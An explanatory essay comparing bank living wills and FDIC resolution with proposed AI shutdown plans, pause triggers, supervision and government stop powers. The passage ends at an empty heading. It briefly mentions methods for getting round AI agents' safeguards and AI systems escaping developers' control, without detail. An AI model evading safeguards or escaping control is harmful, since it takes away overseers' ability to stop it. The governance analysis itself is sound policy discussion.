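# Bank failure planning and AI shutdown planning: where the comparison breaks down

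## What banks plan for and what an AI shutdown plan would cover

A bank's living will, or resolution plan, describes how the authorities could close the bank or break it up in an orderly way after it fails. Regulators began requiring these plans from large banks after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. Some researchers now propose that frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, write similar plans for halting work on a model or taking one out of use. How far the comparison holds depends on why regulators wanted the banks' plans after the crisis.

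### The rescues of 2008

Bank failures are common. In *Too Scared to Use*, a law-review article on living wills, Zhang (2026) counts 3,520 in the United States since 1933, when Congress created the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and deals with failed banks. Only five years since then have passed without a failure. The problem in 2008 was that some firms were so large and so entangled with others that nobody had a workable way to close them.

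Lehman Brothers, an investment bank, had about $700 billion in assets spread over more than 7,000 legal entities. Suska (2017) recounts in *Reappraising Dodd-Frank's Living Will Regime* that Lehman officials thought unwinding the firm might take six months with support from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. On 14 September 2008 they learned that no support was coming, and Lehman filed for bankruptcy early the next morning. Its trading partners rushed to end more than 900,000 derivatives positions, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. Most of these had no published price, and in one dispute the two sides' calculations of what was owed differed by $700 million. A money market fund that held Lehman's debt announced losses on 16 September, and investors pulled more than $300 billion out of similar funds over the rest of that week.

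By then the Federal Reserve had changed course. It arranged an $85 billion loan to the insurer AIG, for which the government took 79.9 percent of the company, and in October Congress authorized up to $700 billion for further rescues. About $245 billion of that went to banks. Most of the rescued firms repaid the money with interest, and Zhang cites an official estimate of $31.1 billion for the programme's lifetime cost, which is small compared with the sums committed. People were angry mostly because shareholders kept the profits in good years while the public stood behind the losses in bad ones. British ministers had faced the same choice between a hugely disruptive insolvency and a bailout. They chose the bailout, which cost £137 billion according to a later Bank of England speech.

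At a City of London banquet in June 2009, Mervyn King, then governor of the Bank of England, proposed that every regulated bank write a plan for its own orderly wind-down, because the authorities had lacked the information they needed to decide what to do with failing firms (King, 2009). King told the bankers that making a will was "good housekeeping" for them as for anyone else. The speech contains only the phrase "making a will", though people often credit King with the term "living will", which members of Parliament were using by July. King did not expect the plans to be enough on their own, and also discussed higher capital requirements for the riskiest banks and new legal powers to wind down large ones. Leaders of the G20 group of large economies called for resolution plans that September, and the US Congress made them a legal requirement in 2010.

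### Recovery and resolution

A bank's recovery plan covers the stage when the bank is in difficulty but its own managers are still in charge and trying to restore it to health. They might sell new shares, raise cash, renegotiate the bank's debts or sell a business. If they fail, the bank enters resolution, in which the authorities take charge, keep the essential services going and divide the losses among the people who financed the bank. A living will is a plan for resolution, so it is written on the assumption that the managers' efforts have already failed.

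The two stages affect each other. The Bank of England speech argues that the threat of resolution focuses managers on finding their own way out, but only if they believe the authorities would carry it out.

### How the FDIC closes a bank over a weekend

Most American companies that cannot pay their debts go to bankruptcy court, but banks do not. Zhang explains that before 1933, unwinding a failed bank took about six years, and depositors then got back only a fraction of their money. Depositors knew this, so they rushed to withdraw at any hint of trouble, and a run can cause the failure of a bank that might otherwise have survived. The FDIC's procedure therefore puts speed first.

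According to the FDIC's *Depository Institution Resolutions Handbook*, the state or federal agency that licensed a bank decides when to close it. The agency typically does so when the bank is insolvent (it owes more than it owns, or cannot pay debts as they fall due), cannot meet withdrawals, or is "critically undercapitalized". A bank is critically undercapitalized when its tangible equity, roughly the owners' stake less items such as goodwill, is 2 percent of total assets or less. Regulators must generally close a critically undercapitalized bank within 90 days.

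During that time the FDIC quietly looks for a buyer. It sends staff to the bank to review the loans, deposits, contracts and computer systems, hires specialists to value a sample of the assets, and opens a confidential online data room to approved bidders, most of them healthy banks. Bidders submit sealed offers, ideally a week or two before the closing date. The FDIC compares the cost of each offer with the cost of liquidating the bank, and by law it must take the option that costs its insurance fund least. If the bank finds new capital in the meantime, the FDIC calls off the process. A sudden run on the bank shortens the timetable.

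The closure usually comes on a Friday. The FDIC becomes the receiver, taking over the powers of the bank's shareholders, directors and officers, and secures the premises and records. On Monday the branches open under another name. For example, the law firm Orrick (2026) reports that state officials closed Small Business Bank in Lenexa, Kansas, on Friday, July 17, 2026, after years of operating losses had left it critically undercapitalized. The bank had $73 million in assets and one branch, which was due to reopen that Monday as part of Farmers State Bank. FDIC (2026) announced that customers would automatically become depositors of the new owner. The expected cost to the insurance fund was about $5.7 million.

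Farmers State Bank took on nearly all the deposits, but buyers sometimes take less. When Georgia closed a bank in LaGrange that spring, the buyer agreed to take on substantially all of the *insured* deposits, according to the FDIC's *Anchor Bank Assumes Insured Deposits of Community Bank and Trust* (2026). Insurance generally covers $250,000 per depositor at each bank for each type of account. If no buyer takes on a customer's uninsured money, the customer must wait for the receiver to sell the remaining assets and may not get all of it back.

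In Zhang's count, about 71 percent of failed banks were sold to another bank. If the FDIC gets no acceptable bid, it can pay the insured depositors itself and sell the assets. For a large or complicated bank, it can also set up a temporary "bridge" bank to keep services running until it finds a buyer.

### The two parts of the Dodd-Frank Act

This procedure applied only to insured banks. It did not cover Lehman, AIG, or the holding companies that own the largest American banks and also own brokers, asset managers and other businesses. Congress dealt with these firms in two parts of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 that work differently.

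Section 165(d) of Title I requires large bank holding companies to write living wills, which explain how they could go through "rapid and orderly resolution" under the Bankruptcy Code, the ordinary insolvency law for American companies. Congress first set the size threshold at $50 billion in assets and raised it to $250 billion in 2018. A plan must describe who owns what within the group, what the group owes and to whom, and how the insured bank is protected from risks in the other businesses. It must also show how to preserve critical functions, which are services such as payments whose sudden end would harm people beyond the firm and its investors. If the FDIC and the Federal Reserve jointly find a plan "not credible" and the firm does not fix it, they can demand more capital or restrict the firm's growth, and after two years they can order it to sell businesses.

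Government auditors who looked at the first three years of resolution plans found that firms spent between 55,000 and about a million working hours a year on them, at an annual cost of $500,000 to $105 million. The most complex banks now file every two years and other large ones every three. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters* (2026) shows that in May 2026 the agencies reported no shortcomings in the latest plans from the eight largest American banks and 56 foreign ones. In September they finished reviewing 15 more. *Fed & FDIC cite 'significant uncertainty' in Amex living will* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that the agencies doubted whether American Express's plan was feasible but made no formal finding against it, so regulators can evidently let a plan through without being sure that it would work.

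Zhang finds it odd that Title I, on paper, sends the largest and most dangerous firms into the kind of court process that Congress had taken ordinary banks out of because it was so slow and destructive. The big banks respond with a strategy called single point of entry, in which only the holding company at the top fails. The banks and brokers beneath it stay open, and the holding company's shareholders and creditors bear the losses.

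Title II is for cases in which even a well-planned bankruptcy would endanger the financial system. It allows the FDIC to take over the whole financial company much as it takes over a small bank, with temporary money from a government fund. Two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board and two-thirds of the FDIC's board must recommend the takeover, and the Treasury Secretary must agree after consulting the President, an arrangement known as the "three keys". They must consider, among other things, whether any private rescue is available. Under the purpose clause in the U.S. Code's *Orderly liquidation of covered financial companies*, creditors and shareholders bear the losses, and managers responsible for the firm's condition lose their jobs.

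No one has yet used the three-key process. In April 2024 the FDIC's chairman, Martin Gruenberg, acknowledged that "there will be questions as to whether it can be done" until the agency has successfully resolved one of the biggest American banks (ABA Banking Journal, 2024). Zhang thinks this lack of practice perpetuates itself, because panicked officials turn to tools they have used before, as they did during the bank failures of 2023.

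### An invented bank

A small example makes the arithmetic of failure easier to follow. Suppose a bank has this balance sheet, in any currency unit.

| Item | Amount | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | 100 | What the bank owns: mostly loans that borrowers owe it, with some bonds and cash |
| Deposits | 80 | Customers' money, much of which they can withdraw at any time |
| Debt that authorities can write down | 12 | Bonds whose holders lose some or all of their claim if the bank enters resolution |
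| Equity | 8 | The shareholders' stake: what remains after everyone else's claims |

The last three items add up to 100 because somebody has a claim on everything the bank owns. When loans go bad, equity takes the first loss, then the debt, then the deposits. If the assets fall to 90, the shareholders lose their 8 and the bondholders lose 2, while the 80 in deposits is still fully covered. Equity and write-down debt together form the bank's loss-absorbing capacity, which here is 20. A larger loss reaches the depositors, or the FDIC where it has insured them.

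Regulators would step in well before then. If all 8 of equity is tangible, a loss of 6.2 leaves equity of 1.8 against assets of 93.8. That is under the 2 percent line, so the bank is due for closure while it still owns more than it owes. The bank could also fail without a loss. If depositors asked for half of their money one morning, it would need 40 in cash, but most of its assets are loans that borrowers will repay over years.

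### Pausing, withdrawing and retiring an AI model

An AI shutdown plan has no settled legal form like the one section 165(d) gives to living wills. Here, the term means a plan that a developer prepares in advance for a pause, a withdrawal or the permanent retirement of a model. Each of these stops a model or work on one. Closing a company is different because the business ends, the staff leave and someone sells what is left to pay the creditors.

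A pause is a temporary halt to training, testing or release. Training uses large numbers of specialized chips, often for weeks or months, to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Developers save copies of the weights along the way, so they can usually stop a run and resume it later from the last copy. The harder questions are who can lift the halt, on what evidence, and whether a halt to training also stops the company's own staff from using an unfinished version, as they may be doing every day. During a pause, the company still sells its existing models and pays for staff and chips, even when the chips are idle. Among the banking stages, a pause looks most like recovery, since the same managers are in charge throughout.

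Withdrawal ends users' access to a released model. If customers reach the model through the developer's own servers, the developer can cut them off quickly, so the plan mostly covers who depends on the model, what they can switch to and how much warning they get. The weights stay in storage, and the developer can restore access once it has fixed the problem. A developer can't withdraw a model this way if it has published the weights for anyone to download, because it can't recall the copies. The company stays open after a withdrawal too, though it loses the income from that model and may owe refunds.

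Developers already retire models for commercial reasons. They announce a date, point customers to a newer model and switch the old one off. Retiring a model on safety grounds would require more, because the retirement is meant to be permanent. The developer would have to find every copy of the weights, including those held by cloud providers or business partners and any versions customers have adapted, then decide whether to delete them all or keep one secure copy for research. The developer could do all of this while remaining financially healthy and selling other models.

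The nearest thing most frontier developers have to such a plan is a safety framework, a published policy on how the company tests for severe risks and what it will do when it finds them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have one. These policies generally rely on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards or a halt. One typical threshold is the ability to give a person with basic scientific training serious help towards making a biological weapon. If tests show that a model has reached the threshold, the company has to put stronger protections in place, such as tighter security around the weights or filters on the model's answers, and hold off on release or further training until it has done so.

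A framework of this kind mainly covers when to act. A shutdown plan would cover the practical steps that follow, such as which engineer stops which training run and who phones the hospital that uses the model.

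## Three views of how far the bank model applies to AI

The case for AI shutdown plans draws on the rules regulators imposed on banks after 2008, and people disagree about how much of that approach carries over to AI. Some think the bank rules serve purposes that AI rules also need to serve, so governments can adopt those purposes without copying the details. Sceptics answer that the rules work only because banking has things that AI lacks, such as agreed measures of risk, and that copying them would make people feel safer than they are. Others, including some AI developers, think a plan for one company is not enough, because its rivals can carry on without it and because someone outside the company has to be able to order a stop. Most of this debate is about financial regulation in general, and only a small part is about living wills.

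### Copying what bank rules do

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, compares AI governance with bank regulation. Some bank rules keep each bank sound, while others, which regulators call macro-prudential, deal with risks that build up across many banks. Mehta argues that AI governance has plenty of the first kind and little of the second, because most existing work covers a single model or release decision. If someone finds a way around the safeguards on one developer's AI agents, the same method may work on similar systems at other companies before any of them has finished its own review. Mehta also sees a gap between finding a danger and acting on it.

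The proposal has two layers. In the first, developers and outside testers report dangerous findings to a government clearinghouse, which passes them to groups of specialists with prepared response plans. In the second, the requirements on a system become stricter as it becomes riskier. Both layers cover systems that developers use internally, because the most capable versions are often used internally before public release and few rules apply to them.

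The design relies on six concepts adapted from banking. Mehta attributes all six to Basel III, the international bank rules written after the 2008 financial crisis, although in the United States living wills come from the Dodd-Frank Act.

| Bank rule | AI counterpart | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Capital buffers that grow with the riskiness of a bank's assets | AI safety buffers | Riskier deployments need more safety testing and more independent audit |
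| A stricter tier for the most important global banks | Systemically important AI institutions | The biggest developers and computing providers face the toughest rules, and small projects face little paperwork |
| Counter-cyclical buffers, which rise during credit booms | Counter-cyclical AI controls | Requirements tighten when capabilities surge and relax when progress slows |
| Public disclosure | Mandatory safety and capability disclosure | Developers publish their computing use, test results and incident counts |
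| Living wills | "AI retirement and emergency shutdown plans" | Plans fixed in advance for interrupting or retiring dangerous models expose hidden dependencies before a crisis |
| Central banks' technical staff | A government unit with machine-learning experts | Regulators can check developers' claims for themselves |

Mehta keeps the purpose of each bank rule but drops its specific numbers and forms. Living wills serve mostly to uncover problems. To write a plan for switching off a model, a developer has to find out what would break, and it is better to learn this before an emergency than during one. King made much the same case for banks' living wills in 2009.

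Mehta's worked example, an invented system called Model X, shows the sort of dependency that could stay hidden. About 400 researchers at one company use Model X as an internal assistant. Although it is an internal tool, Model X also writes to the automated pipeline that checks the company's code, and products further down the line use the pipeline's output. In the example, this link raises the model's risk score. Shutdown planners would also have to find it, because switching off a research tool could stop something that customers rely on.

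Beyond that row of the table, Mehta doesn't set out what a plan should contain, who would judge it, or what would happen to a developer whose plan was poor. The closest thing to such a plan was a set of pause commitments in Anthropic's early safety framework, which the company replaced in a 2026 rewrite. Most of the detail in Mehta's proposal is about the safety buffers, which matter here because they would determine when a developer had to hold back.

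The main measure, Effective Compute-at-Risk, estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

effective compute-at-risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Autonomy and reach each run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely used system in the sector so far. Model X took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train and has an autonomy of 0.70 and a reach of 0.15. Multiplying the three gives a score of about 3.2 × 10²⁵. However, the developer has told the regulator only part of what the model can do with its tools, so each factor has a range of uncertainty, and the rule is to use the top of the range. Autonomy of 0.85 and reach of 0.25 give a score of 6.4 × 10²⁵. The illustrative threshold for the strictest tier is 5 × 10²⁵, so the developer's incomplete disclosure puts Model X in that tier when the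 lower score would not have.

The decision also depends on two other measures. Testers have spent 1,680 hours trying to make Model X misbehave, but most of them work for the developer, and Mehta discounts hours from people who lack independence or full access. After the discount, the total is 588 hours, below the minimum of 1,000. The model also scores 0.62 on a test of whether it behaves safely under pressure, below the minimum of 0.75. The developer must therefore restrict the model's network access, add no users or tools, bring in an independent evaluator, and suspend the link to the code pipeline until an audit is complete. That suspension is a small pause with a trigger, and it is the closest the proposal comes to showing a stop in practice.

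Developers in the tier for systemically important institutions would face the heaviest requirements. The tier would cover developers whose capabilities, concentration of computing power or integration into other systems would make their failure or compromise a problem for the whole sector. Requirements would depend on the company's total footprint, regardless of which model it was running. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) reach a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. They want rules that apply to large AI companies as a whole. American law already takes this approach in financial services and insurance, where risky products change too quickly for a law to list them. The rules could apply to companies above a certain level of annual spending on AI research, which might include five to ten firms in the United States. Living will requirements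 already apply to banks based on their size.

### Supervisors with access and discretion

Someone also has to be able to judge whether a plan would work. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues for officials modelled on bank supervisors. Bank supervisors can read a bank's internal documents, interview employees at every level and look at new products before they go on sale. If something worries them, they have the discretion to require changes without waiting for a new rule.

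For AI, Wills would begin with a law that forbids certain activities, such as training a model above a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. Officials would get regular reports, ask for more if something looked wrong, and sit in on internal meetings. They would also learn about powerful unannounced systems that a developer was using in-house. At first they might only spread good safety practices from one company to another. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, demand changes to a system or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

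Supervision appeals largely because governments don't have to know today which dangers will turn out to be real. Wills accepts that many of the worst ones are still speculative, and sees supervision as a way for governments to build expertise and stay informed while they wait. Besides reading a shutdown plan, a supervisor with these powers could ask a developer to take a model offline and watch what happens.

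Wills acknowledges that supervision carries risks. Officials with wide discretion can be arbitrary, grow too friendly with an industry that pays far better than the government, or hold back useful products out of excessive caution. Companies may struggle to know what compliance requires, and an agency full of developers' secrets is a target for hackers. The full article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, therefore argues that governments should use supervision only where no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal, where supervision could achieve it, and where the goal matters more than the danger of giving officials so much discretion. Wills thinks frontier AI meets all three conditions.

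It is less certain than the comparison suggests that banking passes this test. *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (Tarullo 2026) revisits the spring of 2023, when regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic. These were three of the four largest bank failures in American history by nominal assets, and all three banks had supervisors. Supervisors with access to a firm's books may still fail to act in time, and Mehta wants to close the same gap between finding a problem and acting on it in AI.

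### The false-assurance objection

Mehta's proposal includes the sharpest criticism of itself, in the voice of an imagined reviewer. The reviewer says that its metrics are "estimates layered on estimates", that AI changes too fast for the kind of judgement bank supervisors exercise, and that the government agency chosen to run the scheme currently has little interest in enforcement. On this view, AI would get the ratios, tiers and buffers of bank regulation without the conditions that make them work, and people would be falsely reassured by seeing a dashboard.

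Mehta concedes that AI has no equivalent of a balance sheet that would let an auditor check how dangerous a model is, and no lender of last resort if the safeguards fail. Two other differences deserve more attention than they get.

One difference is that no market prices the risk an AI developer poses to the public. A bank's lenders can lose money if it fails, so they watch it. When they get nervous, they charge it more interest or sell its bonds, and regulators can see the price move within hours. Nobody trades a claim that loses value as an AI model becomes more dangerous to the public. Investors value a developer's shares by estimating its profits, so they count harm to other people only to the extent that the company might have to pay for it. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, observe that investors could price the risk but more often price speed.

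The other difference is the timescale. Credit booms build over years, and the largest American banks file living wills every two years. Mehta estimates that AI's cycles last weeks to quarters. A developer on the banks' timetable might not receive comments on its plan until after it had retired the model.

Banks and their regulators disagree over how to measure risk, but they share tools such as value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose over a given period at a given probability. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe an AI field that has not agreed on how to measure dangerous properties, or even on which properties would be alarming if found. Training compute is the easy substitute, but they show that it can quickly become misleading. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many of the leading models at mathematics and coding, largely by spending longer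 on each question. Its training compute almost certainly fell below the 10²⁶-operation threshold that California's legislature had just tried to write into law.

Mehta's main formula has a related weakness. It scores autonomy against the most autonomous system so far, so the leader always gets a 1. Two leading models a year apart, with the same training compute and the same reach, would get the same score even if the newer one could work unsupervised for far longer. Mehta presents the moving scale as an advantage because it keeps up with the sector, but it also means that the measure could miss part of a general rise in danger.

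Mehta replies that the proposal borrows the function of bank rules and openly marks where the borrowing stops. The metrics are provisional, and a pilot scheme would calibrate them and, if necessary, prove them wrong. Bank rules have the same weakness, since they rely on estimates that banks have gamed. When regulators let banks use in-house models to calculate how risky their assets were, banks chose flattering assumptions. Regulators responded with a floor, so that a bank's own figure can't fall below 72.5 percent of what the standard formula gives. Mehta would adopt similar safeguards for AI, using standard scoring tables and outside audits.

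The reply is fair but incomplete. The pilot would consist of exercises, such as a simulated theft of a model by an insider, that measure how quickly people sort the reports, how long the intruder goes unnoticed, and whether fixes are adopted. Those results would show whether the emergency response works. But the sceptic doubts that a model that scores 6 × 10²⁵ is more dangerous than one that scores 3 × 10²⁵, and the exercises would provide much less evidence about that.

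The objection about measurement has less force for shutdown plans. A developer can list who depends on a model and practise taking it offline without measuring how dangerous the model is, and a practice run has a clear result. Measurement becomes a problem when someone has to decide whether to use the plan.

### Cato's case against a FINRA for AI

A separate warning about models borrowed from finance concerns the regulator. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private, industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers under the supervision of the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy report in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a similar standards body for AI in July 2026. Supporters writing in Lawfare think it is intuitive to apply the model to AI, because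 finance turned to self-regulation for reasons that also apply there: officials knew less than the firms, products changed quickly, and competitors struggled to coordinate. A plan attributed to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, would reportedly put the SEC in charge, but another Lawfare article doubts that the SEC has the technical expertise.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in 2026 that Congress should not copy FINRA in regulating AI. In 1934, Congress mostly left the stock exchanges to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, an early chairman of the SEC, compared the government's role to a shotgun kept behind the door. After self-regulation left gaps, Congress expanded the SEC's powers in 1975, and federal officials came to approve more of the private rules and review more of the private decisions. Cato expects federal control to grow even more in AI, because a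 body that could withhold certification from a model might decide whether a major company could sell its product at all.

A private regulator under loose government oversight exercises public power with too little accountability, but close oversight adds approvals and appeals, which take away the speed that made self-regulation attractive. The Constitution makes this tradeoff harder to avoid, because Congress generally can't give a private body power to coerce people unless public officials keep the final say. In a case brought by a brokerage, Alpine Securities, a federal appeals court concluded that FINRA probably could not expel a member through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the merits.

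Cato would divide the job among several private evaluators, each specialising in one danger and answering to an agency that already knows the subject. A cybersecurity evaluator would report to the federal cybersecurity agency, and a biological one to the health department. The evaluators could develop tests and carry out audits. A federal agency would make any decision to suspend a model or shut a company out of the market, or would promptly review the decision before it took effect.

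Cato criticizes FINRA, which polices how brokers behave, and does not mention living wills, so it would be a stretch to count its argument as evidence against them. Its procedural proposals are more useful for shutdown planning. Cato wants Congress to decide in advance how long an agency has to review a decision, which court hears the challenge, and whether a model can stay in use with temporary safeguards during the appeal. A plan to take a model offline within hours would need these rules settled before anyone used the plan.

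### Public power to stop a model

Some people inside the industry doubt that any one company's plan can do much. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and every country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of all frontier AI development. Anthropic had taken a similar position the month before, stopping short of calling for an immediate pause by one lab because, it said, this would change who leads the field without producing the wider deliberation needed (Quartz, 2026). A credible slowdown would require several well-funded labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that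 the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace by 12 September.

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that antitrust law might prevent the companies from coordinating a pause. That is one reason to look to governments. Another, from Rosenbacke and colleagues, is that developers build the systems and make the decisions, while outside evaluators can check and warn but have no authority to stop anything.

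In a framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) proposes a legal power to stop, or at least discourage, developers from releasing models that could well cause a catastrophe. The rules would cover companies that train models using more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They address four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. Developers would test for these dangers, publish the results, and let at least one independent evaluator examine the models and publish a review.

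Anthropic offers a menu of enforcement options and leaves the choice to lawmakers. Under the main one, an agency could act in four situations:

- The developer has not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's own assessment or the independent one found a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with the safeguards running.

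The agency could then seek fines, or a ban on deploying further models until the developer fixes the problem. In extreme cases, it could require the developer to restrict access to a model already in use.

This would give officials much less room than Wills wants. The agency could act only on one of the four listed grounds, not on its own view of the risk, and lawmakers could require it to go to court first, with temporary orders available when a catastrophe looked imminent. Mehta's list of possible failures suggests why a developer would want such limits. A government with this much power over AI companies could demand backdoors or punish a firm that was out of political favour. Anthropic has reason to consider this, since Quartz reports that the government added it to a national security blacklist for refusing to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous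 weapons.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, bases his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration instead of bank regulation. He wants officials to block or reverse the release of an AI system that fails safety tests, as they would with an aircraft. The aviation comparison suits AI better than the banking one in one respect, because officials can ground a type of aircraft while its maker stays in business, which is close to what happens when a developer withdraws an AI model.

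The industry is divided on the central power, which is the power to block a deployment. OpenAI had published its own federal blueprint a few days earlier, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a line-by-line commentary on that document, notes that OpenAI's evaluator could not block a deployment. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) judged that Anthropic's ideas went far beyond anything Washington was then seriously considering, and expected critics to accuse the company of using strict rules to protect its lead. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI* reports that in the same month, ahead of any legislation, the Trump administration effectively restricted Anthropic's most capable models and asked OpenAI to hold back a new one, which amounted to an unwritten licensing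 scheme.

Anthropic's framework is an incomplete substitute for a shutdown plan. The remedies it lists concern release and access, so an agency could force a developer to withdraw a model, but not to halt a training run or delete a model's weights. The framework doesn't require a developer's safety policy to include a plan for carrying out a stop order. Its summary, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, mentions infrastructure for shutting down AI systems that escape their developers' control, but as a subject for further research. The framework also applies to developers one at a time and doesn't slow the whole field. However, it would hold equally capable models to the same standards, so a rival with the same problem should in principle face the same order.

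A company's own plan can still be useful. Banking combines such plans with outside authority. A bank writes its living will, regulators can reject it, and the FDIC's power to take over the bank serves as a backstop. Even Rosenbacke and colleagues, who want a supervisor with authority to stop an AI system, would start with one company acting alone. It would publish the name of the person who can order a stop, the date the arrangement began, and whether anyone has ever used or tested it.

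### Where the views part

The most immediate of the four disagreements is over what should trigger the plan. A bank regulator can use a 2 percent threshold. Mehta would use scores that sceptics distrust, and Anthropic would let an agency act on an evaluator's finding or on missing paperwork.

People also disagree about what kind of loss a failure would cause. Bank rules deal with money that can be divided up afterwards, whereas the dangers on Anthropic's list would injure people who never dealt with the company.

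Some would start with a single developer's shutdown plan, while others think its rivals would simply gain by moving ahead when it stopped. Banks' living wills exist largely to keep services such as payments running, and Mehta expects AI to have hidden dependencies of its own. But Anthropic says little in its proposal about the customers who would lose access when an agency orders a developer to cut it off.

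## Clear triggers, and danger that grows with success

A bank's living will comes into use when the bank is failing. American law defines failure partly by numbers that every bank already reports, but AI developers report nothing comparable. A developer may be most dangerous when its models are strongest, which is probably also when it is selling the most. A shutdown plan triggered by financial trouble would then not be used while the danger grew.

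Two large banks failed in 2023 with healthy capital ratios, which weakens the bank side of this contrast. There is evidence that supports the AI side, since OpenAI paused work on its most capable models twice in 2026 for reasons unrelated to its finances.

### The 2 percent line

The 2 percent line for closing American banks comes from the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. Regulators let hundreds of insolvent lenders stay open, hoping they would recover, and many lost even more. In 1991 Congress took away much of that discretion. It sorted insured banks into five categories by how much capital they had and told regulators what to do about banks in the lower ones.

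The categories use several ratios. The easiest to follow is the leverage ratio, which is a bank's core capital (mostly shareholders' equity) divided by its total assets. A bank needs at least 5 percent to count as well capitalized and at least 4 percent to count as adequately capitalized. Below 4 percent, it must give its regulator a plan to rebuild its capital and faces limits on growth and dividends. Below 3 percent, the regulator can make it sell new shares or replace its directors. The 2 percent threshold for the lowest category uses tangible equity instead of core capital.

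The invented bank from earlier started with equity of 8 and assets of 100. If all its equity counts as both core and tangible, and the other ratios are left out, losses move it through the categories like this:

| Loss | Equity | Assets | Equity ÷ assets | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 100 | 8.0% | Well capitalized |
| 3 | 5 | 97 | 5.2% | Well capitalized |
| 4 | 4 | 96 | 4.2% | Adequately capitalized |
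| 5 | 3 | 95 | 3.2% | Undercapitalized |
| 6 | 2 | 94 | 2.1% | Significantly undercapitalized |
| 7 | 1 | 93 | 1.1% | Critically undercapitalized |

Once the bank has lost 7, the 90-day deadline for closing it has started. Congress could have picked 3 percent instead of 2, but the threshold is useful because it is public, the bank's managers didn't choose it, and officials can't easily put off acting once a bank has crossed it.

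Suppose an AI developer has revenue of $10 billion a year. Its new model crosses a capability threshold because it can find unknown flaws in well-protected software and write working attacks without human guidance. Companies will pay a lot for help finding the holes in their own software, and revenue doubles to $20 billion. Profits rise, equity grows, and lenders offer better terms. A supervisor who judged this company by the bank table would move it up a category. The accounts correctly record what the company owns and owes, but the danger is to other people's computers and would affect the accounts only if someone sued or customers left.

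In this example, sales and danger rise together because the same ability causes both. But a model could get better at spreadsheets and bring in plenty of money without becoming more dangerous. A developer short of cash could also have a dangerous model and spend too little on securing it. Revenue is therefore a poor measure of danger, and a trigger for an AI shutdown plan has to measure something else.

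### Two banks that failed with good ratios

Silicon Valley Bank's parent company ended 2022 with common equity of about 12 percent of its assets, weighted by risk, which was above the 7 percent it needed. Regulators closed the bank ten weeks later.

Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its customers' money into long-dated bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Accounting rules let a bank record bonds at roughly what it paid for them if it intends to hold them until they mature. Silicon Valley Bank had about $91 billion of bonds recorded this way, and their market value was about $15 billion lower. Its parent company's entire equity was about $16 billion. Scaled to assets of 100, that is equity of 7.6 and an unrecorded loss of 7.2. Silicon Valley Bank was in much the same position as the invented bank after its loss of 7, but its official ratios still put it in the top category.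 Anyone could find the loss in the published accounts.

On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of other bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed to raise capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March. California's banking regulator closed it that morning, citing inadequate liquidity and insolvency. A shortage of cash led to the closure within two days, after a year of falling bond prices in which the capital categories had not triggered one.

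Credit Suisse, one of Switzerland's two biggest banks, ended 2022 with a capital ratio of 14.1 percent, although it had lost 7.3 billion Swiss francs that year and clients were leaving. On 15 March 2023 the Swiss authorities said it met the capital and liquidity requirements for systemically important banks. Four days later they announced its emergency sale to UBS.

Neither bank's resolution plan helped much. Silicon Valley Bank had submitted a living will to the FDIC in 2022, but Zhang writes that American regulators "threw out the resolution playbook" during the run. The FDIC guaranteed the failed banks' uninsured deposits, and the Federal Reserve set up emergency support for the whole banking system. The Swiss authorities also abandoned their planned approach. Zhang points to officials' lack of practice with these tools and to the tools' narrow scope. A living will deals with one firm,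 while in a panic depositors at many banks need reassurance at once. A trigger based on one bank's accounts has the same limitation.

Capital ratios tend to lag a bank's real condition, even in calmer times. A loan loses value when the borrower's business starts to struggle, but the bank may not record the loss until the borrower misses payments, and managers usually have reasons to be optimistic. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed how the 1991 rules had worked since 2008. One purpose of the rules was to limit losses to the insurance fund, but every bank that had come under them for lack of capital and then failed had cost the fund money. The FDIC also expected to lose money on Small Business Bank in Kansas, despite years of warning.

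The capital trigger is clear, and it works reasonably well for a small bank in slow decline, but Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse never tripped it.

### Risk that builds up in good times

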